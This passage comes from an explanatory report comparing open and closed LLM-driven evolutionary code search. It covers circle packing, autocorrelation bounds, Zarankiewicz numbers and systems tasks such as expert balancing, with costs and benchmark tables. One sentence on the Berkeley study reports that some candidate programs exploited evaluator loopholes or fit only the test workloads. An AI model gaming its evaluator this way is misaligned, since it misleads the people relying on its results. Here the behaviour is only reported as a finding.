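| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 600 | 2.0991 | 2.2491 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 200 | 2.3498 | 2.5225 |

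These scores allow overlaps of up to a millionth. Under AlphaEvolve's stricter rule, ThetaEvolve's best published result is 2.635983. The larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, beat AlphaEvolve's score even without test-time training. Training helped the smaller model much more, but its best score was still below the simple grid's 2.541.

After training on circles, the smaller model also did better than the original version on two tasks it had not trained on.

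ThetaEvolve's other new bound was for the first autocorrelation problem, where a lower ratio is better. AlphaEvolve had by then improved its own bound to 1.5032. Wang and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model the starting program and prompt that Google DeepMind had published, and without training it reached 1.5068, which beat the human record of 1.5098 but not AlphaEvolve's bound. When they added AlphaEvolve's best function as another starting point, the model lowered the bound from 1.503164 to 1.503133, or about 0.002%, mostly through small adjustments.

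The two records are therefore different kinds of evidence. On circles, a small open-weight model started from a simple program and found a better solution than AlphaEvolve's. On autocorrelation, it made a tiny improvement to a solution that AlphaEvolve had already found. (A later system, TTT-Discover, started from scratch and reached 1.50286.)

ThetaEvolve also generates far more programs than the other open systems. The 65 steps of training produced about 33,000 programs, and the 100 steps without training produced about 51,000. Testing 33,000 programs, 16 at a time with a limit of 70 seconds each, takes at most about 40 hours. Renting eight A100s for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $640, and generating the programs and training the model would cost more. A university group could afford this, but it is about 100 times what CodeEvolve spent on calls to Qwen.

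### The circle results compared

| System | Open framework | Open-weight model | Models | Candidates | Cost, where known | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | No | No | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | – | – | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve | Yes | No | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 460 | – | 2.63429 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Yes | No | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 family | 150 | – | 2.63598 |
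| CodeEvolve | Yes | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | About 400 | $34.50 | 2.63597 |
| CodeEvolve | Yes | Yes | Qwen3-Coder-30B | About 900 | $6.20 | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 33,000–51,000 | Perhaps $640 or more | 2.63598 |

For CodeEvolve, the number of candidates is the approximate number of calls it took to pass AlphaEvolve.

Squeeze Evolve also succeeded with open-weight models, combining GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B to reach 2.635896, just above AlphaEvolve's result. During the search, it relied on the models' confidence in their answers instead of running the programs. It tested a selection of candidates only at the end.

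Circle packing no longer separates the best systems. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares several frameworks that use the closed model Claude Sonnet 5, and all reached 2.63598 in at least one run. Newer models may also have been trained on published solutions.

### Where open systems fall short

CodeEvolve's developers compared their system with AlphaEvolve on nine problems, including the circle problem. Two others involve packing regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Another two involve placing points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. The table gives the square of this ratio for 16 points, and apparently for 14 as well.

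| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen | CodeEvolve with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 16 points in a plane | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88925 | 12.88923 |
| 14 points in space | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16765 | 4.16579 |
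| 11 hexagons | Lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons | Lower | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 1.55438 |
| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 0.87067 |

CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine problems, counting its runs with Gemini. With Qwen alone, it beat AlphaEvolve on three. It came within about 0.1% of AlphaEvolve's results on the rectangle problem and the problem of 14 points in space.

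On the hexagons, Qwen's results were about 2% worse than AlphaEvolve's. Gemini did better than Qwen but still fell short of AlphaEvolve. For 12 hexagons, Gemini stopped at almost exactly 4 and OpenEvolve with Qwen stopped at 4.0001. Both searches may have found a regular arrangement that is hard to improve by small steps.

On both autocorrelation problems, by contrast, Gemini did worse than Qwen, so a stronger closed model was evidently not enough to close the gap. On the first problem, neither model reached even the human record of 1.5098.

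Evaluation compute may explain part of the shortfall. On the first problem, CodeEvolve's best runs gave each program six minutes, while AlphaEvolve's programs had 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). On the second, CodeEvolve's best runs allowed one minute, but Wang and colleagues report that programs behind the best results often ran for much longer, sometimes for hours. AlphaEvolve's winning function has 50,000 separate steps, so improving it takes a lot of computation.

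ThetaEvolve's result supports this explanation. It allowed nearly six minutes to test each program its 8-billion-parameter model wrote for the second problem. It reached 0.9469, well above both of CodeEvolve's scores and the human record of 0.9414, but below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. However, ThetaEvolve also used training and many more candidates, so the longer tests may not be the main reason for its higher score. Finding out would require testing the same open-weight model with several time limits.

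### Framework, budget or model?

In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (May 2026), Xu, Qi and colleagues tested OpenEvolve with GPT-5, a much stronger model than those in OpenEvolve's original circle experiment. They limited each run to 100 generations and $50. The best of three runs scored a surprisingly low 2.541, the same as the simple grid with one extra circle.

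They compared this with their own method, BES, which they added to ShinkaEvolve. BES combines parts of earlier programs and also has the model break the task into smaller goals, each with its own test. A program can then earn credit for partial progress. They repeated the experiment with two open-weight models. Each cell below gives the average score, followed by the best:

| Framework | GPT-5 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) |
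|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.418; 2.541 | 2.534; 2.541 | 2.526; 2.542 |
| GEPA | 2.537; 2.541 | 2.541; 2.541 | 2.499; 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.478; 2.565 | 2.558; 2.595 | 2.458; 2.536 |
| ShinkaEvolve with BES | 2.623; 2.632 | 2.617; 2.623 | 2.565; 2.600 |

GLM-5.2 had a higher average than GPT-5 in three of the four frameworks. With GPT-5, switching from OpenEvolve to BES raised the average by about 0.2, more than changing the model did within any one framework. This suggests that the framework can matter more than the choice among strong models, at least with short searches. None of these combinations matched AlphaEvolve.

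However, 2.541 is not the limit of what OpenEvolve can do. Its results vary widely with the model, the budget and the setup:

| Model with OpenEvolve | Open-weight | Length of search | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Yes | 512 programs | 1.2634 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Yes | 307,200 programs | 2.1773 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Yes | Similar to CodeEvolve's | 2.6245 |
| GPT-5 | No | 100 generations | 2.541 |
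| GPT-5.1 | No | 200 iterations | 2.6307 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 111 iterations | 2.63598 |

An open-weight model with 30 billion parameters did better here than GPT-5, probably because the experiments used different prompts and settings. The run with Sonnet 5 shows how much a slightly longer search can help. Its result improved from 2.6298 after 100 iterations to 2.63598 after 111.

The GPT-5.1 result comes from *optimize_anything* (2026), which compares two frameworks running the same model. OpenEvolve's 200 iterations cost $6.85. The other framework, also called optimize_anything, reached 2.63598 in 63 evaluations for $3.18. It gave the model more detailed feedback, including the size of each overlap and a picture of the packing.

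A few runs per framework cannot show which is better in general. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test with four open-weight models and three mathematical problems. They compared 30 versions of the search procedure and generated more than 3.1 million replies. Their simple baseline always took the best program so far and asked for several changes to it.

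After correction for the number of comparisons, no version was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Complete OpenEvolve-style searches did worst. So a framework that performs best on circles with one model may not do so on another problem or with another model.

Model size had a clearer effect on the circle problem. With the baseline, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 78% on average over repeated sets of five runs, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 94%. The models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both reached about 98%, although the larger one had half as many attempts. Very small models seem to do worse on this problem, but going from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters brought no visible benefit.

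Gupta, Lei and colleagues also found a way to spend a small budget well. Scores halfway through a search were a good guide to the final result, so they started 12 searches with different procedures and repeatedly stopped the weakest. They kept five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. The total cost was

(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5 full searches.

This gave an average score of 85.75% across all models and problems, compared with 84.35% for five full searches with the baseline and 82.49% for five with a single randomly chosen procedure.

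### New bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers

Most of these experiments try to match or slightly improve known results. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve on cases where they knew of no earlier explicit lower bounds.

In the version they studied, the goal is to fit as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s with *m* rows and *n* columns, without any three rows and three columns having 1s in all nine places where they cross. In a 3-by-3 grid, the maximum is 8, because a single 0 is enough to meet the condition. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the size of the grid. In an 11-by-21 grid, there are 165 ways to choose three rows and 1,330 ways to choose three columns, which makes 219,450 combinations.

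Any valid grid proves a lower bound. If it has as many 1s as a known upper bound allows, it settles the exact value. Bhan and colleagues settled three cases this way:

| Grid | Maximum number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 11 by 21 | 116 |
| 11 by 22 | 121 |
| 12 by 22 | 132 |

They also found lower bounds for 41 other open cases, some only one below the known upper bound.

Each candidate program produced two grids. The first earned points for its number of 1s, but only if it was valid. The points doubled if it equaled the best grid so far and quadrupled if it beat it. The second grid could break the rule and earned up to half a point for having fewer violations than expected by chance. For an 11-by-21 grid with 116 1s placed at random, that expectation is about

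219,450 × (116/231)<sup>9</sup> ≈ 445.

The second grid thus rewarded programs that were getting close to a valid solution. Some of the winning programs built the grid from a repeating pattern, others removed some 1s and tried to put more back, and some did little more than print a finished grid.

Each case took at least 300 iterations, at about 10 minutes per 100, and cost about $15 to $30. At that price, all 51 cases in the study, including seven with known answers, would cost about $765 to $1,530.

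Bhan and colleagues used closed models, starting with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later replacing Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. They observed that the cheaper models could design a good basic program, but that stronger models were needed to get close to the upper bounds. They did not run the same searches for longer with only the cheaper models, so the later gains might partly come from the extra iterations.

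These results show that researchers can produce new mathematics with a small budget and an open framework, but they are not evidence about open-weight models. Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence, having raised a cap-set bound with mainly open-weight models, although they relied on a symmetry from the FunSearch project.

The new Zarankiewicz bounds may also have been fairly easy to find, since few people had looked for them. The system found the maximum in only four of the seven cases with known answers, so a longer search or a better method could probably improve some of the 41 new lower bounds.

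## Does matching those results show that frontier resources are unnecessary?

Open systems have equaled or beaten AlphaEvolve on several mathematical problems, sometimes for a few dollars. This may not show that frontier resources are unnecessary, for four reasons: the answers were already public, the problems may be easy, people may do the important work when they set up the search, and open-weight models are themselves expensive to train.

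### Known results are easier to reproduce

Anyone who repeats one of AlphaEvolve's searches knows in advance that a better answer exists and roughly how good it is. Many open systems give the model this knowledge. The circle-packing prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) states AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635 and adds that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns. In *CURIO* (2026), the prompt for the first autocorrelation problem describes a published method as inspiration. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 write hints for three of ThetaEvolve's five problems, so those runs of small open-weight models got some help from closed frontier models.

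Hints can make a search more reliable. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) by running ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem. With its usual prompt, which includes the 2.635 target and advice on optimization methods, all three runs reached ShinkaEvolve's record. When the prompt contained very little expert knowledge, one run in three reached it.

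Newer models may also have seen the published solutions in training. Gideoni and colleagues ruled this out by using Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends in January 2025, four months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. A very simple search with Gemini 2.5 Pro still matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems.

The best reply to this objection is that open-weight models have also found answers better than any published before. One example is a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The goal is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size, *A* and *B*, so that the most common difference *a* − *b*, with *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*, occurs as few times as possible. For *n* = 2, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces each difference only once.

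For large *n*, the smallest possible value of the largest count is about *cn*, and mathematicians have tried to determine the constant *c*. Any good way of splitting the numbers gives an upper bound on *c*. AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that TTT-Discover, which combines search with test-time training, then lowered it to 0.380876 with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. That improvement is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The search started from random solutions and found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve's was symmetric with 95. A typical run costs about $500.

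Liu, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound again, to 0.380862, in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Their method, TTME, leaves gpt-oss-120b's parameters unchanged. The model keeps two sets of notes, one on how to write programs that run properly and one on the ideas behind changes that improved the score, and consults both when it writes new programs. In tests with the smaller Qwen3-8B, TTME needed about 4 to 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per problem, roughly a sixth of what test-time training needed.

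These records can't be copies of AlphaEvolve's answers, but later groups could choose from a list of problems on which Google DeepMind had already shown that this kind of search could make progress. The new Zarankiewicz bounds came from outside that list, though they relied on closed models.

### Some of the problems are easy

If almost any competent search can solve a problem, an open model's success on it means little. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper:

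- Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favor programs with high scores.

Each method had $20 per problem. The simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used a mix of Gemini 2.5 models.

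| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
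| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances between points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of these differences could be due to luck. The authors had little reason to favor the simple methods, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.

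Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues also retested the procedure that ShinkaEvolve had evolved for answering competition mathematics questions. On new questions, the procedure did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. Its earlier advantage came largely from noisy tests on a small set of questions.

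Because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong closed model, this comparison casts doubt on the need for elaborate search frameworks, not on the need for strong models. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* includes a similar test with gpt-oss-120b. Independent sampling, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover each generated 25,600 replies per problem. The table also includes TTME with the same model:

| Method | Erdős (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
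|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result by people | 0.380927 | 1.5097 | 0.9414 |
| AlphaEvolve, latest results | 0.380924 | 1.5032 | 0.9610 |
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.5100 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.5072 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.5029 | 0.9591 |
| TTME | 0.380862 | 1.5027 | 0.9608 |

On Erdős's problem, an open-weight model beat AlphaEvolve with no evolution at all. On the autocorrelation problems, independent sampling did not even reach the human records. (OpenEvolve's scores may be too low, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its reply.)

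Some of the packing problems don't need a language model. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues gave them to two conventional, general-purpose solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial Xpress. They wrote down the rules for circles in a square much as a textbook would. These solvers divide the possible solutions into regions, calculate a limit on how good any solution in each region could be, and discard the regions that can't beat the best solution so far.

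A typical run spent 5,000 seconds on local searches from random starting points and 10,000 seconds on the global search, using one processor thread. At 5 cents per core-hour, that costs about 21 cents. Running all five solver configurations would cost about $1, not counting the Xpress license.

For 32 circles, the solvers reached 2.93957, compared with 2.93794 in the AlphaEvolve white paper. AlphaEvolve later matched the solvers' score. Berthold and colleagues also set records for packing 26 and 27 circles in a rectangle whose shape can vary, and for fitting nine equal circles into the smallest possible ellipse, where they reduced the area by about 1%.

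The solvers did not prove that the 32-circle packing is the best possible. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so π Σ r<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> ≤ 1, and it follows that

Σ r<sub>i</sub> ≤ √(n/π) ≈ 3.19 for n = 32.

This limit is still 8.6% above the best known packing.

Language models often end up using similar tools. Berthold and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's circle-packing program came to use a standard optimizer from SciPy, a free Python library, and TTT-Discover's programs use the same technique. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent packing 29 circles noted that random changes to a hexagonal arrangement led to a total of 2.84267. Every other method the agent tried gave the same total or a lower one.

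These findings weaken the case for frontier models, because a solver with no language model can match some of AlphaEvolve's results. They also make circle packing a poor test of open models. If a conventional solver can reach a score for about $1, an 8-billion-parameter model that reaches the same score isn't necessarily nearly as capable as Gemini.

The autocorrelation problems are a better test because simple sampling fails on them. With the right search method, gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve on the first and came within 0.03% of it on the second. The kissing number and the problem of sums and differences of sets may be harder, since every $20 search fell well short of AlphaEvolve on them. The experiments with ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and TTME included neither problem.

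### People do part of the work

Before any search begins, someone has to decide what a solution looks like and how to score it. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much this matters on the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three $20 searches got the same result. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and to cover a wider class of functions. With the new formulation and the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But AlphaEvolve's own results also benefited from expert advice, so the objection applies to Google's searches as much as to open ones.

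In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined what the searches themselves contribute. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four frameworks and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. A language model labeled every change to a program with one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 changes, its labels mostly agreed with a person's.

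Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of change, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Changes to a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the usual odds of an improvement, and changes that made it more efficient had 1.61 times. Adding an outside software library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times, but this figure is the least reliable because there were only 104 such changes and the model's labels for them agreed poorly with the person's.

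The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines deleted earlier from one of its ancestors. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

To see how much of the progress was just tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took intermediate programs from mathematical runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model chose which numerical settings to change, and a conventional tuning method tried 24 combinations of values. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one case, the full run had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs raised the score to 0.886.

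The language model still did important work, because it had to write a program worth tuning. These results suggest that the model contributes most when it finds a good structure, and that much of the later search is an expensive way to adjust numbers. A small group could save money by stopping the search earlier and tuning the best programs.

In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), Peng, Lan and colleagues had the model do some of the analysis that a human expert might otherwise do. In most evolutionary coding agents, the model writes each new program in a single reply. AgenticEvolve instead runs three agents that can write and run up to ten experiments before submitting each candidate program. The agents can't see the data used for official scoring. The researchers also ran the system without experiments to isolate their effect.

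They used three inexpensive models and ran each version five times. The table shows how far the resulting bin-packing rules exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins on a standard set of 20 test problems, with the average cost of the model calls per run:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9% ($1.08) | 4.1% ($4.48) | 3.1% ($3.69) |
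| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.1% ($0.42) | 5.6% ($0.56) | 5.3% ($0.34) |
| OpenEvolve | 5.1% ($3.06) | 5.0% ($0.69) | 5.5% ($1.10) |

For comparison, FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more bins than the minimum, and best fit used 5.8% more. Experiments helped with every model and also on a job-scheduling task, but they made the search several times as expensive. When both used GLM, AgenticEvolve and OpenEvolve did about equally well on bin packing at the same cost.

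One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The bins held 150 units and the items ranged from 20 to 100. The agent generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of best fit's wasted space was in gaps of less than 20 units, too small for any item. It then estimated *U(L)*, the space that a bin with *L* units free would eventually waste, and placed each item of size *s* where it would reduce the expected waste most:

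score = U(L) − U(L − s).

A gap below 20 units is wasted entirely, while larger gaps usually wasted 7 to 11 units. Suppose larger gaps always waste 9. Putting a 50-unit item into a bin with 52 units free leaves a gap of 2, so it scores 9 − 2 = 7. A bin with 100 free scores 9 − 9 = 0, and one with 60 free scores 9 − 10 = −1. The rule therefore gives higher scores to placements that leave either a tiny gap or one large enough to be useful. Herrmann and Pallez found the same idea when they analyzed FunSearch's rules by hand. After some tuning, the agent's version cut the excess on the hidden test data from 6.6% to 5.4%.

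Peng and colleagues still chose the task, wrote the evaluator and told the agents how item sizes were distributed. AgenticEvolve thus reduces the human analysis needed during a search, but still requires someone who can define the problem.

### Open models came from large training runs

The larger of ThetaEvolve's two models has 8 billion parameters, but it was not cheap to create. Alibaba trained the original Qwen3 model. DeepSeek then used distillation, training it further on answers written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters. The best results of TTT-Discover and TTME came from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained and released.

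A rough calculation shows how much computing this involves. Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model would need

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Training Qwen3-8B took about 400,000 times as much computing as Liu and colleagues report for one TTME search with the model. On rented A100s at $2 an hour, the training might cost around $8 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the larger models used for distillation. A university group could pay for many searches but probably not for the training.

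These discoveries needed a large AI developer at some point, but they don't necessarily need one now. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, others can keep using them without the developer's help or permission. The developer has already paid for the training, which also benefits many other uses. A group deciding whether it can afford a search today only needs to consider the cost of running the model and testing the candidates.

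If nobody had trained large models, some of the packing results would probably still have been found, since conventional solvers do just as well. There is little reason to think the same of the harder problems. In FunSearch, random changes to programs did far worse than changes made by a language model, and ThetaEvolve's 1.5-billion-parameter model could not match a simple grid of circles. Small groups can keep using the open-weight models they already have, but they depend on larger developers for better ones.

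## Can outsiders speed up real computing systems with the same method?

AlphaEvolve's savings at Google came from schedulers and kernels, which are harder for outsiders to work on than mathematical problems. Outsiders need the right chip to test a kernel and realistic workloads to test a scheduling rule, and a program that passes every test can still fail in production.

Outsiders have nevertheless improved real computing software with this kind of search. Some rented AlphaEvolve from Google, some combined an open framework with closed models, and some used only an open-weight model.

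### Renting AlphaEvolve

All Google Cloud customers have been able to buy access to AlphaEvolve since July 9, 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer's software requests candidate programs from Google, scores them and sends back the scores. The scoring can run anywhere, so private data and special hardware can stay with the customer, but Google still receives the code to be improved.

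Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the speed of one of its largest pipelines for training machine-learning models and improve the model's quality. The search tested nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks, or about one every five minutes. That rate is modest, though Klarna may have run many longer tests in parallel.

Doubling the speed halves the computing time. If a search and the work around it cost $21,000, they would pay for themselves on a computing bill of $42,000, compared with $3 million for the 0.7% saving from Google's scheduling rule.

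Other customers report large gains too:

- Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, sped up both the training and the use of its models of the forces between atoms by about four times, according to Novikov and colleagues.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, improved the performance of its code editor by 15–20%. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* specifies that the gain was in the delay before the editor completes a line of code.
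- Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut the running time of forecasting programs by more than 90% on test data and improved key accuracy measures by more than 22%.
- Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to its Frontier supercomputer, which compiled and ran candidate kernels on its own AMD GPUs and checked their numerical accuracy. The laboratory calls this an encouraging first step but gives no figure for the speedup.

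Most of these percentages are far larger than Google's 0.7% and 1%, partly because they describe single programs rather than a whole fleet. The customers' starting programs may also have had more room for improvement. Google chose which customers to quote, and it doesn't say how many others tried AlphaEvolve and gained nothing.

All the figures come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ points out that no independent benchmarks exist. The announcement gives no price, so the cost of Klarna's three-week search is unknown.

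Klarna had its own pipeline to test, so it didn't need Google's data centers, simulator or workload records. But it did use Gemini and Google's search framework. The customer results are evidence that consequential optimizations don't require Google's private infrastructure, though they don't show whether a weaker model would have found them.

### Eleven tasks at Berkeley

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried the method on 11 tasks in networking, databases and other computing systems (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Barbarians at the Gate*). They mostly used OpenEvolve, an open alternative to Google's search framework, with closed models from Google and OpenAI.

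| Task | Result against the comparison program | Search time | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 9% better repair score | 8 hours | $10 |
| Compressing a language model | Similar size, 14.2% worse at predicting text | 12 hours | $20 |
| Copying data between clouds | Same cost | 1 hour | $5 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | Same balance, 2 or 5 times faster | 5 hours | $10 |
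| Placing models on GPUs | 18.5% cheaper | 40 minutes | $5 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | Similar reuse of earlier work, 3 or 3.9 times faster | 1 hour | $7 |
| Ordering a batch of database transactions | 20% or 34% better | Under 2 hours | $20 |
| Using spare cloud machines in one region | 7% higher savings on average | 5 hours | $20 |
| Using spare cloud machines in several regions | 26% lower cost | 1 hour | $5 |
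| Designing a cheaper form of attention | 7% better on average | 4 hours | $15 |
| Organizing a team of AI agents | 7% better on a programming test | Under 2 hours | $15 |

Where the table gives two figures, Cheng and colleagues report one in their summary and another in their detailed account.

Nine of the 11 searches improved on the comparison program in some way, and all 11 together cost at most $132. That figure excludes the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which usually took a few hours to a few days per task. At an engineer's wages, that work would cost much more than the searches.

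The result on spare cloud machines could help groups that own no computers. Cloud companies rent out unused machines at discounts of 60–90% but can take them back at any time. A job with a deadline needs a rule for when to use a discounted machine, when to wait for one, and when to pay full price.

The best published rule compares a job's progress with a steady schedule. When the job falls behind, the rule takes any cheap machine available, even one that will probably disappear soon. Each switch requires setup time, so the job can keep moving between machines without getting much done. The evolved rule tracks how stable the supply of cheap machines has been recently. If there is time to spare, it skips those that seem unlikely to last.

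Cheng and colleagues used 30% of their records of machine availability to guide this search and reported results on the full set. A rule counted as valid only if it met every deadline. The search sent a fifth of its model calls to GPT-5 and the rest to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it depended on some of the strongest models of the time.

The comparison programs varied in quality. No published rule handled several regions, so the researchers adapted the single-region rule themselves. A 26% gain over that adaptation is less impressive than a gain over a well-tested competitor. In another version of the transaction task, where the program doesn't see the whole batch in advance, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen that method in training.

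They also found that some candidates exploited loopholes in the evaluator or worked only on the workloads used in the search. Most of their tests ran in simulators, and they don't report putting the evolved programs into service.

### How a $10 search beat a frontier lab's code

The expert-balancing task closely resembles work at a large AI company. A mixture-of-experts model has experts spread over many GPUs. If the most heavily used experts share a GPU, that GPU finishes late and delays the others. A balancing program makes extra copies of those experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. It has to run again whenever the pattern of use changes.

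The search started from a program released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That program sorts the experts from busiest to least busy and gives each one to the GPU with the least work so far. It does this one expert at a time in a slow Python loop, which takes about 540 milliseconds.

A frontier lab, which Cheng and colleagues don't name, had given them access to a faster private version. It deals out the experts in a zigzag. If the sorted experts have numbers *i* = 0, 1, 2, … and there are *G* GPUs, let

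b = ⌊i/G⌋ and p = i mod G.

Expert *i* goes to GPU *p* if *b* is even and to GPU *G* − 1 − *p* if *b* is odd. Suppose that eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs. The first four experts go to the GPUs in order, and the next four go in reverse:

| GPU | First expert | Second expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
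| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Without the reversal, the totals would be 12, 10, 8 and 6. Real loads seldom come out this evenly, but the formula also lets a computer work out all the places at once, because each expert's place depends only on its number. The lab's version takes 19.6 milliseconds.

OpenEvolve found the same zigzag without seeing the lab's code. At first the zigzag didn't help and sometimes made the balance worse. The large gain came when the search applied it at several stages of balancing. The final program takes 3.7 milliseconds and balances the load as well as the other two.

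The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the even cheaper Flash Lite, and the evaluator was a 168-line simulator. So beating a frontier lab's private code on this task didn't require the strongest models or a large testing system. The models are unlikely to have learned that code in training, because it wasn't public.

The lab might still save very little GPU time by switching to the evolved version. If it rebalances once a minute and the GPUs stop work while the program runs, they would be idle 0.9% of the time with DeepSeek's version, 0.033% with the lab's version and 0.006% with the evolved version. The lab would therefore save less than 0.03% of GPU time, while someone still using DeepSeek's version would save about 0.9%.

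### Kernels from an open-weight model

TTT-Discover, which set a record on Erdős's problem with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, also used that model to write GPU kernels. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports TTT-Discover's entries in two competitions run by GPU Mode, an online community of kernel programmers. A run of 25,600 replies costs about $500, as it did on the mathematical problems.

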